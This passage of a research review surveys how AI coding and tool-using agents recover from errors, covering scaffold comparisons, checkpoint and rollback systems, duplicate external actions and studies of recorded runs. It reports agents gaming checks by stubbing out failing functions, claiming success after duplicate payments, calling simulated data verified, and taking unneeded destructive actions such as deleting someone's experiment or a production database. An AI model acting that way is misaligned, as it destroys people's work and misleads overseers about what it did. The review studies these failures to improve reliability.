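In February 2026, METR compared two commercial scaffolds with simple ones and found no statistically significant difference in the agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop that takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's own Triframe. METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each commercial scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

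Triframe checks actions before carrying them out. One copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The benefit of these checks may depend on the model. The GPT-5 result might suggest that they help, since Codex is a simple loop, but METR's preliminary measurements indicated that Opus 4.5 did better in the basic ReAct loop than in Triframe.

Claude Code prompts the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, but this did not always lead to recovery. In one run, Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. When METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed. METR also notes that Claude Code and Codex usually work with a user, who was absent from these tests, and that GPT-5 was not the version OpenAI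 had tuned for Codex.

Liu and Han found similarly small effects with seven models and three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, and the run stops if the history outgrows the model's context, whereas the other two compress the history and continue. Yet across four models, with about 400 tasks or more for each, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

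*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested OpenHands-SDK, a scaffold with more explicit recovery features, such as built-in retries and verification steps. OpenHands-SDK solved 50% of 50 terminal tasks with one model and 46% with another, the same rates as OpenCode. A third scaffold, Goose, solved 48% and 38%. When the task was to write a new program, OpenHands-SDK solved 69%, against 38% for the others, but there were only 16 such runs per scaffold.

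The failures suggest one reason the retries added so little. OpenHands reached its 40-turn limit in 17 of its 100 runs, and another 14 ended with a plausible but wrong solution. OpenCode had no turn limit, only the 15-minute limit that applied to all three, so its equal score does not show that the retries were worthless.

The scaffolds differed far more in token use, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per solved task. Vats and Golev think this reflects how much text each scaffold sends per turn, although differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may contribute.

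### Scaffolds that make a large difference

Other comparisons have found much bigger gaps between scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third added a separate role that reviewed progress and could ask for revisions. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 percentage points, or 14 points when runs affected by a software defect counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

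Starace also found that the two planning scaffolds recovered from mid-run errors more often than ReAct on the harder questions, while making fewer tool calls. This is some of the most direct evidence that a scaffold can improve recovery. But ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser where the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The highest accuracy on the harder questions came from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the scaffold that only planned and executed, so a reviewing role was not necessary for a good result. The software required a plan at the start, so the experiment cannot show whether agents put more effort into early work when recovery improves.

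Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models across more benchmarks, using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one designed for the benchmark gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. After they accounted for price and benchmark, scaffold choice explained more of the variation in accuracy than model choice. On GAIA, the same switch helped some models and hurt others.

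One of their comparisons is more relevant to recovery. On a scientific programming benchmark, every model was more accurate and cheaper to run with Self-Debug, a scaffold that lets the model revise its program after seeing it fail, than with the general scaffold. The two scaffolds also differed in the tools they gave the model and in how it acted, so debugging may not explain the whole benefit. Gundlach and colleagues say their data cannot separate the contributions of individual components.

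### Reconciling the results

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing cost with success. The 40-fold and 100-fold figures describe how much an agent spends, and a scaffold can be far cheaper without failing less often. Cost affects the hazard only when the budget is small enough for the agent to run out, as with OpenHands's 40-turn limit. METR's much larger budgets mostly removed that constraint.

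The type of task also matters. A coding agent with a command line can run the program and read the error messages in any of these scaffolds, so it already gets much of the feedback it needs to recover from errors. On GAIA, what the agent can find and check depends more on the tools in its scaffold. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made planning and review more useful.

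A scaffold's measured benefit also depends on which scaffold it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues measured almost everything against one general scaffold, and they point out that the alternatives would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. A poor connection between scaffold and benchmark can have an even larger effect. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, although an adapter has nothing to do with how well an agent recovers from errors.

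Chance accounts for some of the rest. Liu and Han cite ten runs of the same unchanged agent on SWE-bench whose scores differed by up to six points. They calculate that a 45-task test detects a true difference of 12 points only about half the time. Vats and Golev ran each combination once on 50 tasks, so both the ties and the gaps of up to eight points in their results are weak evidence.

These experiments isolate selection better than any other recovery method. The Terminal-Bench tests with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 used completed runs and changed only the rule for choosing among them. Meyerson and colleagues combined small steps, voting and the removal of suspicious answers, although they measured the effect of the removal separately. Comparisons of whole scaffolds change the prompts, the tools and the handling of long histories along with the recovery methods. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a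 study of the source code of coding agents, argues that such parts depend on each other and cannot be evaluated in isolation. If so, switching off only the retries in OpenHands would show how much they help there, but the same retries might help more or less in another scaffold.

One result from Liu and Han does point to a specific recovery feature, which is asking the model to continue after a reply hits the limit on output length. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on 445 tasks. The deficit was associated with replies that hit this limit, after which OpenCode did not ask the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within about two points of each other on the same tasks, and OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. A feature that helps an agent recover from one kind of failure can therefore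 add several points for a model that often fails that way, and averaging over models can hide the gain.

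## Experiments on checkpoints and rollback, and what they cannot restore

Most models in the *SecondChance* experiment could not repair a damaged environment, even with information about which action had caused the damage. Rollback avoids the repair because the software restores the state from before the error, and the model only has to do better on its second try. How well this works depends on how much of the agent's state the software saved.

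### What a checkpoint contains

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents, and grouped them by what each one restores. The table gives an example of each group.

| What the checkpoint covers | Example | When it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, intermediate results and pending steps | LangGraph | After each stage of a workflow | Project files, running programs |
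| Project files | Hermes | Before the agent changes a file or runs a command that looks destructive | Running programs, files over 10 MB, most of the conversation |
| A whole isolated computer, including memory and running programs | E2B | When the developer's code requests it | Everything outside that computer |

Checkpoints that save more state take more time and storage. Some systems can restore parts of a checkpoint separately. In Cline, a coding agent, the user can restore the files, the conversation or both.

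AgentRewind, built by Zhuang and colleagues, rolls back both the conversation and the project files. It logs every model call and tool use, and saves the files each time. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it requests a list of earlier points in the run, picks one, and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong. The software then stops the current process and starts a new one. It restores files that the agent has deleted or changed since the chosen point, and removes any it has created. It rebuilds the conversation up to that point from the log, without calling the model or running any tool again. It then adds the notes from this and all earlier rewinds, which are the agent's only record of the branches it abandoned, and the model continues from there.

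### A test of the checkpoint formula

Zhao and colleagues tested their formula for the overhead of rollback on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 calculation steps. At each step, the model multiplied the current number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. In calibration runs it made an error on 4.9% of steps, which implies it should complete 45% of chains without a mistake. On a separate set of chains, it solved 51 of 100.

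Zhao and colleagues then added a program that checked the result at fixed intervals and sent the model back to the last accepted result if the new one was wrong. The last column of the table uses the measured number of attempts and counts each check as one call to the model.

| Steps between checks | Attempts per segment, forecast | Attempts per segment, measured | Cost per chain, in model calls |
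|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 24.2 |
| 16 | 2.23 | 2.08 | 35.4 |

At this number of calls per check, checking every four steps used the fewest calls of the intervals they tried, as the formula had predicted. The formula also correctly predicted that the best interval would be eight steps when a check took four calls, and that checking only at the end would be best when a check took 16.

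In a further test, Zhao and colleagues fixed the rule for choosing an interval in advance and ran it on 100 new chains. The rule gave an interval of four steps. One chain failed, and the chains used an average of 25.2 model calls, as forecast. A chain without checks uses 16 calls, so cutting the failure rate from about half to 1% took a little under 60% more calls.

The check in these tests was perfect. The program combined the known constants for each segment into one formula and computed the right answer, so it could have solved the whole chain without the model. The second test counted each check as only 0.874 of a model call, the figure for asking GPT-6 Astra itself for a yes-or-no verdict. On real tasks, few agents can get checks this accurate for the same fraction of a model call. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic of rollback works for a real model whose error rate varied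 sharply between points in a chain, but it did not measure how often an ordinary verifier would let a wrong result into a checkpoint.

A second experiment used a fallible verifier, but it retried single steps rather than rolling back segments. Zhao and colleagues linked competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset into chains of 16, in which later problems depend on earlier answers. GPT-6 Astra got all 70 test chains right when it solved the problems one by one and also judged each answer, and 65 right when it answered each chain in a single call. This is only weak evidence that the first method is more reliable, because if the two were equally reliable, all five differences would still favour the same method about one time in 16. The verifier may also not account for the whole improvement, because solving the problems one by one without it, with the full history in view, gave 67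 correct final answers.

### Letting the agent choose when to go back

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on messier work. They prepared 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checks in order. When an agent submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it missed. A run fails if five submissions in a row miss the same requirement, and there is no limit on steps or tokens. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

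| What happens after a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The agent continues, and a small second model can block its actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| The agent restarts from the beginning with a record of past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| The agent can rewind to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Assuming the tasks are equally long and the hazard is constant, the rise from 62.2% to 87.8% means the hazard per step fell by about 73%. The advantage over restarting was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.4 mini. In the second row, a poor verifier nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate.

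One task shows how rewinding can work better than restarting. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, leaving six deliberately malformed ones untouched. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. The agent that continued from there could not recreate their exact contents. The agent that restarted got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind returned to a checkpoint just before the catalogue step, which restored the files and kept the repaired library. It left itself a note about the setting and then finished the task.

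Zhuang and colleagues also switched off parts of the system. GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of tasks without restored files and 51.2% without the notes. With files and notes restored but the conversation left as it was, it completed 65.9%. The first two figures are below the 62.2% for an agent that never rewinds, so a partial rollback can be worse than none. The first result fits Pakhomov and colleagues' earlier finding that a corrected history can hurt when the environment still contains the error. The second makes sense if the agent repeats the plan that failed. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues judged that a restore alone would have been enough in only about a third of the failed runs they studied.

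In the most direct comparison, Zhuang and colleagues made two identical copies of each of 50 failed runs. They told the agents in both copies about the repeated failure and asked for a different approach. Agents that could only continue rescued 8% of the runs, while agents that could rewind rescued 30%.

AgentRewind also raised GPT-5.4's success rate on the 82 tasks by 16 to 26 points across three other scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain over continuing was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%, and restarting lowered the rate to 70.8%. AgentRewind's advantage was greatest on tasks where the agents that continued had the longest runs. Rollback may matter more on long tasks, but those runs were long partly because the agents were stuck, so the grouping also selects tasks with more to recover from.

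The agent decides when to rewind, but it depends on a reliable test program to learn that something is wrong, as Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge. It would have no reason to rewind after a silent error that no test covers.

### Letting a reviewer choose, and keeping the lessons

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let the agent request a rollback but leave the decision to a reviewer, which is another call to the same model. The reviewer checks the run after a request and also at regular intervals, or sooner if it has detected signs of trouble. If it approves a rollback, a selector finds the stretch of the run that probably caused the failure. It then picks the latest checkpoint there that would remove the obstacle, to preserve as much good work as possible.

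The agent keeps a structured memory across rollbacks. This memory contains the goal, facts about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an explanation of the latest failure. It omits claims about the agent's present state. For example, an agent that picked up a key before a rollback should remember where the key was but not assume it still has the key.

Yu and colleagues tested this method, which they call RIR, on household tasks and science experiments in simulated text worlds, and on the GAIA questions. The table gives average success rates across the three benchmarks. Reflexion has the model write down lessons from its mistakes without restoring the environment, and GA-Rollback is an earlier rollback method.

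| Model | No recovery method | Reflexion | GA-Rollback | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

GA-Rollback did worse than using no recovery method for two of the three models. On the science tasks, it rolled back about three times per task, while RIR did so about once. Each rollback makes the agent redo work and may take it off a good path. RIR did worse than Reflexion in one of its nine tests, on GAIA with the strongest model. Yu and colleagues partly attribute this to a 24-step limit, which left few steps for a second attempt.

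On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time with no recovery method, 69.4% with rollback but no memory, 70.5% with memory but no rollback, and 76.8% with both. Using both added 8.9 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. This agrees with the AgentRewind tests, where rewinding without notes did more harm than good.

It is less clear whether the agent or a schedule should trigger reviews. RIR still succeeded on 73.4% of these tasks when reviews happened only at the agent's request, and on 74.5% when they happened only at fixed intervals. Combining requested reviews with fixed-interval reviews gave 69.0%, with more rollbacks. Yu and colleagues credit the remaining improvement to adaptive timing. But adaptive timing lowered the success rate when the agent could not request reviews, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

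### What a restore misses

These experiments took place in controlled environments where the software could restore nearly everything that mattered. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo the effects of messages an agent has sent or money it has spent. AgentRewind cannot undo requests to outside services or changes in programs that run outside the project folder.

Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which a restore can go wrong even if the software brings back everything it saved:

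- The checkpoint may omit something the agent needs, such as a running program.
- Its parts may come from different moments. An agent may keep the record of a passed test after the restore has replaced the files it tested with an older version.
- The outside world may have changed since the checkpoint, so that a price or a permission is out of date.
- The model may make different choices the second time, which no longer fit the results it kept from the first.
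- The checkpoint may contain no record of an outside effect, so the agent produces that effect again.

They replayed 347 recorded benchmark tasks in each of five systems and found such faults in all three groups of checkpoints, though in different proportions.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can make it pay the same bill twice. Ordinary software has this problem too, but it usually retries with an identical request, which the bank can recognise as a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model writes the request again, and the new version may differ. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a case where the restored agent generates a new reference number for a transfer, so the bank accepts it as a separate transaction. The paper also cites warnings from the maintainers and documentation of several agent frameworks about repeated tool calls or outside effects that a rollback does not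 undo.

AgentRewind does not repeat actions from before the checkpoint, because it reads their results from its log. But the agent is about to retry the actions it took after the checkpoint. If one of them was a payment, the agent can learn only from its note that it has already paid.

### Logs of released effects

One remedy is to record every external action in a log that rollback does not change. When the restored agent tries to repeat an action, the software returns the recorded result instead of sending a new request. This works if the log is complete and shows whether each action took effect. It fails when the connection drops after a service has acted but before its reply arrives.

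*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created this situation in 12 workflows with two small Llama models. The agents completed 83.5% of runs without a fault. When the reply was lost and the software retried the request, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate effect. A method with a local log did only slightly better, at 51.7%, because it could not check with the service whether the interrupted request had gone through.

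Stronger models often check whether an action took effect before retrying it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. When a reply went missing, the strongest models, instructed to do everything exactly once, duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs because they checked first. Weaker models duplicated one in 18%. But even the strongest models duplicated an action in 56% of runs when the first request was slow and took effect after they had checked, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

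Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of slow requests. Suppose a request to publish a post times out, and the agent looks and finds no post. The request may have been lost, in which case the agent must resend it to complete the task, or it may still be on its way, in which case resending it will publish the post twice. The agent can't tell which has happened, so any rule that always completes the task after a lost request will also produce a duplicate when a request is delayed long enough. Waiting solves this only if the agent knows the longest possible delay, and few services state one.

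### Requests that are safe to repeat

An *idempotency key* is a label that the agent attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the original result without repeating the action. The agent can then resend the request until it gets an answer, however slow the first one was.

When Li gave every service in the simulation this feature, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the second. When software attached the keys automatically, the share of tasks completed with no duplicates rose to 99%. Automatic retries without keys lowered this share from 72% to 50%. A scaffold that retries everything can therefore turn a harmless network fault into a lasting error.

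Idempotency keys have no effect unless the service recognises them. In tests by Sah and colleagues, only three of the 12 services did. On those three, agents that could do the task always recovered without creating duplicates. Across all 12, keys lowered the duplicate rate only from 53.3% to 45.4%.

In Li's tests, the agent also reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. An evaluation that checks only whether the required post or payment exists would count many of these runs as successes and so understate the rate of lasting errors.

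### Compensating actions

An agent may be able to offset an unwanted effect that has already happened, for example by refunding a charge or deleting a record. *Planarian* (2026) automates this by passing each request that changes an outside service through a software layer, which records how to reverse the request. On rollback, the layer reverses the requests, starting with the most recent, and then the system restores the local files.

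Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives this example and adds that compensation gets harder when several agents work at once, because one agent may already have built on what another is trying to undo. The reversal can also fail or be the wrong one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for asking a language model to find the reversing action, since the model may invent one. Even a successful reversal does not erase the effects the error had before it was reversed. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer had still paid twice until the refund.

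Another approach is to hold outside actions back until something has checked them. Wang and colleagues note that this removes the need to undo them, but it suits only actions that can wait. An agent can hold back a final report until the end of a task, but it cannot delay buying a software licence that it needs to do the work.

All these remedies work only if someone has prepared for the particular action. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews earlier recovery systems and finds that their guarantees about outside effects rely on explicit mechanisms of limited scope, such as compensating actions, or on a proof that excludes outside calls. Such preparation is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covers.

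### Which early costly actions a checkpoint protects

A checkpoint protects work the agent finished early, such as a script, a cleaned dataset or a repaired library, if the saved state includes it. A system that saves only the conversation cannot restore a lost script. Hermes skips files over 10 MB, which could include the dataset. AgentRewind deletes caches and build folders when it restores, so an agent that spent an hour compiling a program may have to compile it again.

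Rollback helps much less with early actions whose effects fall outside the checkpoint, such as buying a licence, ordering stock or hiring a contractor. The agent may buy the same licence twice, and it can recover the money from a bad purchase only if the seller allows a refund. If the two duplicate rates in Li's tests applied to a $1,000 purchase, and each duplicate meant paying once more, duplicates would add $40 to the expected cost if every service used keys and $280 otherwise. The software would have to earn correspondingly more to break even.

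Better checkpoints should therefore make building a tool more attractive relative to buying one, at least for an agent that takes these risks into account. Zhuang et al. and Yu et al. measured how often agents finished their tasks, not how they divided their effort between early and late steps, so we can't tell from their results whether agents respond this way. The advantage of building shrinks if the seller's system detects duplicate orders and accepts returns, because a mistaken purchase is then nearly as easy to recover from as a mistaken file edit.

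## Studies of recorded agent runs and reports from deployment

The experiments described so far changed part of a run, such as its history, verifier or checkpoints, and measured the effect. Researchers can also read logs of runs that nobody altered. These logs show the errors agents make in ordinary work and what they do next, but not what would have happened with different software.

### After the first mistake

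*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, by Rahman, Kim and colleagues, analysed 2,518 recorded runs. It is also the source of the earlier figures on clustered errors and of the verifier Scout. The runs were 565 attempts to fix software issues, 1,851 tasks in a command-line terminal (which the paper calls computer use) and 102 analyses of biological data. Most runs used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

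Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given what it knew at the time and that led away from any path that could still solve the task. AI judges then checked whether the agent acknowledged the mistake in its later reasoning.

Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, they showed no sign of noticing it. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. These figures exclude the 43% of failed runs in which the annotators could not identify any single mistake.

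Noticing the mistake made almost no difference to the outcome. In software engineering, agents that noticed succeeded as often as those that did not. In terminal tasks, agents that noticed succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 16% for those that did not. This fits the earlier experiments, in which most models could not repair an error even after someone had pointed it out.

### Correct steps on top of a mistake

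Agents solved only 19% of terminal tasks after a first mistake, although the labels for individual steps seem more encouraging. In the earlier figures on clustered errors, the step after a wrong one was correct about 60% of the time in software engineering and 42% of the time in terminal tasks. At those rates, a series of wrong steps would last only 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in terminal tasks.

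The two results are compatible because the labels show whether each decision was correct, not whether the work still contains an error. In the billing example, an agent that has written a price in cents may then build a good invoice page. That step is correct given what the agent knows, but the price is still wrong, so the run is still contaminated in the three-state model. If we used 42% as that model's chance of recovery per step, with the earlier 5% chance per step that contamination turns into failure, the model would predict that agents repair 89% of errors in time.

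In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operate desktop programs and websites. For each error, they specified what had to be visible for it to count as resolved, such as the right page being open again. Agents resolved 725 of the errors without help, half of them within two steps on the desktop and three on the web. The next table covers the 727 runs that contained at least one error.

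| Errors the agent repaired | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Repairing one error is not enough if another remains. But the table probably understates the value of partial repair, because runs in the middle row contain at least two errors, while runs in the last row may contain only one. The last row also shows that some unrepaired errors are harmless.

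The counts for the three models that worked on desktop tasks let readers separate base reliability from recovery. The rates per run are this report's own calculations.

| Model | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Between the two Claude models, unrepaired errors per run fell by two-thirds. The lower error rate alone would have cut them by 48%, and the higher repair rate alone by 37%. Newer models can therefore have a lower effective hazard both because they make fewer errors and because they repair a larger share of them. Kimi K2.5 made fewer errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but repaired a smaller share, leaving a similar number unrepaired.

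Duan and colleagues also found that after repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Another explanation is that some types of error are easy to repair, so an agent that has repaired one is likely to repair the next.

### Feedback, tasks and scaffolds

After a first mistake, software engineering agents solved 72% of their tasks, compared with 19% for terminal agents. They recovered more often even though they were worse at noticing mistakes, overlooking 76% of them in their reasoning. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each environment provides. Software engineering agents can run tests, which expose mistakes they overlooked and confirm repairs. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no equally good way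 to check a fix.

The software tasks may have been easier. We can estimate how much this matters from the runs in which the annotators found no mistake. The published figures imply that about 77% of these runs succeeded in software engineering and about 51% in the terminal.

| | Software engineering | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, no mistake found | about 77% | about 51% |
| Solved after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
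| Difference | about 5 points | about 32 points |

A mistake was associated with a much larger drop in success in the terminal than in software engineering, so easier tasks do not explain the whole gap. But the mistakes in software engineering may have been less serious, which would produce the same pattern even if tests did not help.

Rahman and colleagues go further and conclude that recovery depends on the task and its feedback, not on the scaffold, because they saw similar failures in all four scaffolds they examined. This conclusion is weaker because the software and terminal runs came from existing datasets in which scaffolds were not randomly assigned to tasks. OpenHands and SWE-agent appear only in the software tasks, Terminus 2 appears only in the terminal tasks, and only mini-SWE-agent appears in both. If agents recover more often in OpenHands than in Terminus 2, either the scaffold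 or the tasks could be responsible.

Liu and Han gave the same models the same tasks in different scaffolds, and their experiments are better evidence that scaffolds matter little for coding. Even so, feedback depends partly on the scaffold, since one that runs the tests after every change gives an agent feedback it would otherwise have to seek out. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery and on differences between domains as directional because those findings rest on smaller samples.

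### Harm in runs that succeed

A run can also cause damage while reaching its goal. In one recorded run, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still counted the task as solved because the project worked.

Rahman and colleagues' main AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions across all their runs. None was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. The judge classified 75% of the actions as irreversible. The most common were overwriting files (19 cases), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). The two judges differed widely on how many solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, with one counting 3 and the other 14.

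Human labelers had marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps. Deleting someone else's experiment, for example, can count as correct because it does not lead away from a solution to the assigned task. A verifier trained only to catch mistakes in the task could therefore approve many harmful actions.

Whether such an action can be undone depends on what the scaffold has saved. A snapshot of the whole machine would have restored the deleted experiment. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when agents were short of space or other resources and cleared files to keep going. An agent in that position may destroy the results of earlier work, including its own, to finish the current task.

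### Where failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues traced each of 95 failed runs to the fault that caused the failure. Most of the runs came from teams of agents that answered research questions using the web and other tools. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields.

In the 88 runs from the main dataset, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared after another 67% of the run's length. In a 100-step run, the fault would enter at about step 18 and the symptom would appear at about step 85. As in the billing example, a scaffold that kept only a few recent checkpoints would have no clean state left by then. The fault may also be in an early tool or dataset, in which case everything the agent later builds on it will inherit the problem.

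In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs they received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a verification agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

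None of the responses worked, largely because of how Wang and colleagues chose their cases. They studied only failed runs and looked in each for the earliest fault that led to the failure, which excluded any fault the agent had fully repaired. The study therefore shows how attempts at recovery go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often they succeed. Agents may also ignore evidence in successful runs without consequences.

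The earlier finding that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs rests on the same judgement about causes, and nobody reran the agents to check it. In 56 other runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

Wang and colleagues compared Claude's annotations with an older set of human labels that marked the decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs. The starting point Claude marked was within one step of the human label in 59% of runs. It was earlier than the human label in 37 runs, often because the false assumption was already in the plan before an agent acted on it. They did not measure how well Claude's annotations agreed with human ones made on the same form.

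One of their findings doesn't depend on the annotator because it comes from a text search of 58 runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of the runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and the agents' loop crashed. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A scaffold can therefore raise the effective hazard as well as lower it, and a benchmark that records only wrong answers would count these failures against the model.

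Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, also found that failures start early. They studied 1,184 failed terminal runs, using labels that an AI model drafted and two people checked. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, and by about step 16, half had shown a visible sign of the error. In a typical failed run, then, the warning came too late to help. The sample leaves out successful runs, in which agents may have repaired errors because a warning came early.

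### A port with a million checks

Reports from real projects show recovery methods working together on a much larger scale. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude, mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, worked at a time and finished in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

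The project depended on a test suite that Bun's developers had already built, with more than a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they could run on the new version unchanged. When the agents had translated all the files, none of the code worked. Software then turned about 16,000 compiler errors into a list of tasks for the agents, and later did the same with failing tests. For each batch, one agent wrote a fix, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

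Version control, which stores successive versions of a project's files, can act as a set of checkpoints, but a rollback that is safe for a single agent can destroy other agents' work when they share files. About two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing one copy of the project began setting aside and resetting uncommitted changes, which interfered with each other's work. Sumner banned those commands, had agents save only specific files, and divided the agents among four separate copies of the project.

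The agents also satisfied checks without doing the work. When told to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. Sumner gave the reviewers a rule against elaborate excuses for workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

All the tests passed before Sumner merged the new version of Bun, but developers later found 19 regressions, which are features that used to work and no longer did. These errors were silent, and both the tests and the reviewers missed them. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In Rust, the test version ran the whole line, but the final release skipped it, including an action the program needed. Developers have fixed all 19 regressions, and the programmer Simon Willison found signs of the new Bun in a copy of Claude Code (Willison, 2026).

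The project also began with time-consuming preparation. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, had agents analyse how the program manages memory, and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. Sumner chose to do this, so it does not show that agents would prepare this way on their own. Sumner also watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong, so a human did part of the recovery.

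Nobody carried out the same port without the tests, the reviewers or Sumner's supervision, so we cannot tell how much each lowered the failure rate, or how far such a strong model would have got without them. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, but that does not show how agents would have performed without these safeguards.

### A deleted database

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted an online course platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The engineer who ran the platform describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026). The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and tracks the ones it manages in a *state file*.

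Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind. Without that file's list of what already existed, Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began to create a second one. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state file so that the agent could compare the two systems. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real platform. The agent then decided that the simplest way to finish the clean-up was to have Terraform delete everything Terraform managed. Grigorev thought this was reasonable and let the agent continue.

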